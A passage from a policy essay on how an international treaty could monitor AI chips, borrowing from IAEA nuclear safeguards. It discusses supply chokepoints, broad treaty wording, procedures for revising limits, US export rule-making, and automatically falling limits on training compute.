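Some buyers then ran short of electricity and finished buildings. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in.

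By 2026, both logic dies and memory were short. China was short mainly of memory, since SMIC had wafers to spare for AI dies.

An agreement drafted in 2023 might have focused on CoWoS, and one drafted in 2026 might focus on memory. Either focus could look misplaced within three years. A shortage helps inspectors while it lasts, but for monitoring it matters more whether every chip passes through a stage and whether anyone could copy that stage in secret. These conditions also change more slowly. For example, every AI chip will still need a logic die when 3 nm wafers are plentiful.

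Broad wording would also help an agreement keep up with changing technology. The 1972 model refers to "an isotope separation plant", which covers plants that use magnets as well as those that use centrifuges. A chip agreement could refer to any plant that joins logic dies to memory, instead of naming CoWoS. That would also cover Intel's bridges and whatever replaces them, though chips without HBM would need separate wording.

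### Keeping an agreement up to date

Numerical limits go out of date however well they are worded, so negotiators would have to decide who may change them and how. The nuclear system has several procedures for making such changes, some much easier than others.

| What changes | Nuclear procedure | Chip counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic points and methods at a plant | The state and the IAEA revise the Subsidiary Arrangements, with no amendment | Positions of cameras and counters in a fab |
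| Ceilings on routine inspection | The state and the IAEA agree, once the agency's board finds the change reasonable | Inspection days for each plant |
| List of nuclear materials | The board adds a material, but the addition applies only in states that accept it | Definition of a controlled chip |
| The safeguards agreement | Both parties must agree, with a simpler procedure possible for the technical half | Basic duties to report and admit inspectors |
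| Wider access | Each state decides whether to bring an Additional Protocol into force, often after ratification | Access to undeclared sites |

Plant-specific arrangements are the easiest part to copy. Under the 1972 model, a state must report relevant changes to a plant early enough for inspectors to adjust. The agency also reviews its choice of strategic points when operating conditions or inspection technology change. A fab that converts a line from 5 nm to 3 nm, or sends half-finished wafers to another building, could report this the same way.

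The list of materials is a worse model. The consent rule caused little trouble for nuclear safeguards because the materials that can fuel a bomb hardly change. The definition of a controlled chip might need revision every year, and if each country could refuse each revision, members would soon follow different rules. A chip agreement would probably have to put the definition in a technical annex that a central body could change for everyone.

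Scher and colleagues' draft agreement allows its limits to change after it takes effect. It is governed by an executive council that starts with only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want few governments involved in changes so that the agreement can adapt more quickly. But other countries would have to accept limits on their industries that they had little say in, and either founder could presumably block a change.

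Scheduled reviews would give more countries a voice, but they could be too slow. NPT members hold a review conference every five years. If efficiency tripled every year, the computing needed for a given result would fall by a factor of 243 in that time. A yearly technical review would limit the change between reviews to about a factor of three, and a larger conference could meet less often to consider the basic duties.

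The United States can change its export rules faster than any treaty could be changed. It often issues interim final rules, which take effect first and can be revised after public comment. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security answered 43 comments on its 2022 rule. One commenter had asked for more notice, and the bureau replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and get important chipmaking equipment. An international body that lowered a limit would face the same tradeoff, because notice that helps companies adapt also gives buyers time to stockpile.

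Fast rule-making also has drawbacks. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that the November 2026 rule will immediately disrupt chip designers in Israel and some other countries unless they already have American approval. Policy can reverse quickly too. The US government issued its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, in January 2025, announced in May that it wouldn't enforce it, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Companies can adapt to such changes at some expense, but a rival government would hesitate to give up its own chips under such unstable rules.

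An easy procedure may also go unused. The 1972 model does not specify the 8 kg figure for plutonium, so the IAEA could lower it without amending any agreement, but it has kept the figure despite criticism like Cochran's. Negotiators could guard against this by making reductions automatic. For example, a limit on training could fall to a third of its previous level every year unless the council voted otherwise. Starting from $10^{24}$ operations, it would reach $10^{22}$, the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring, in a little over four years.
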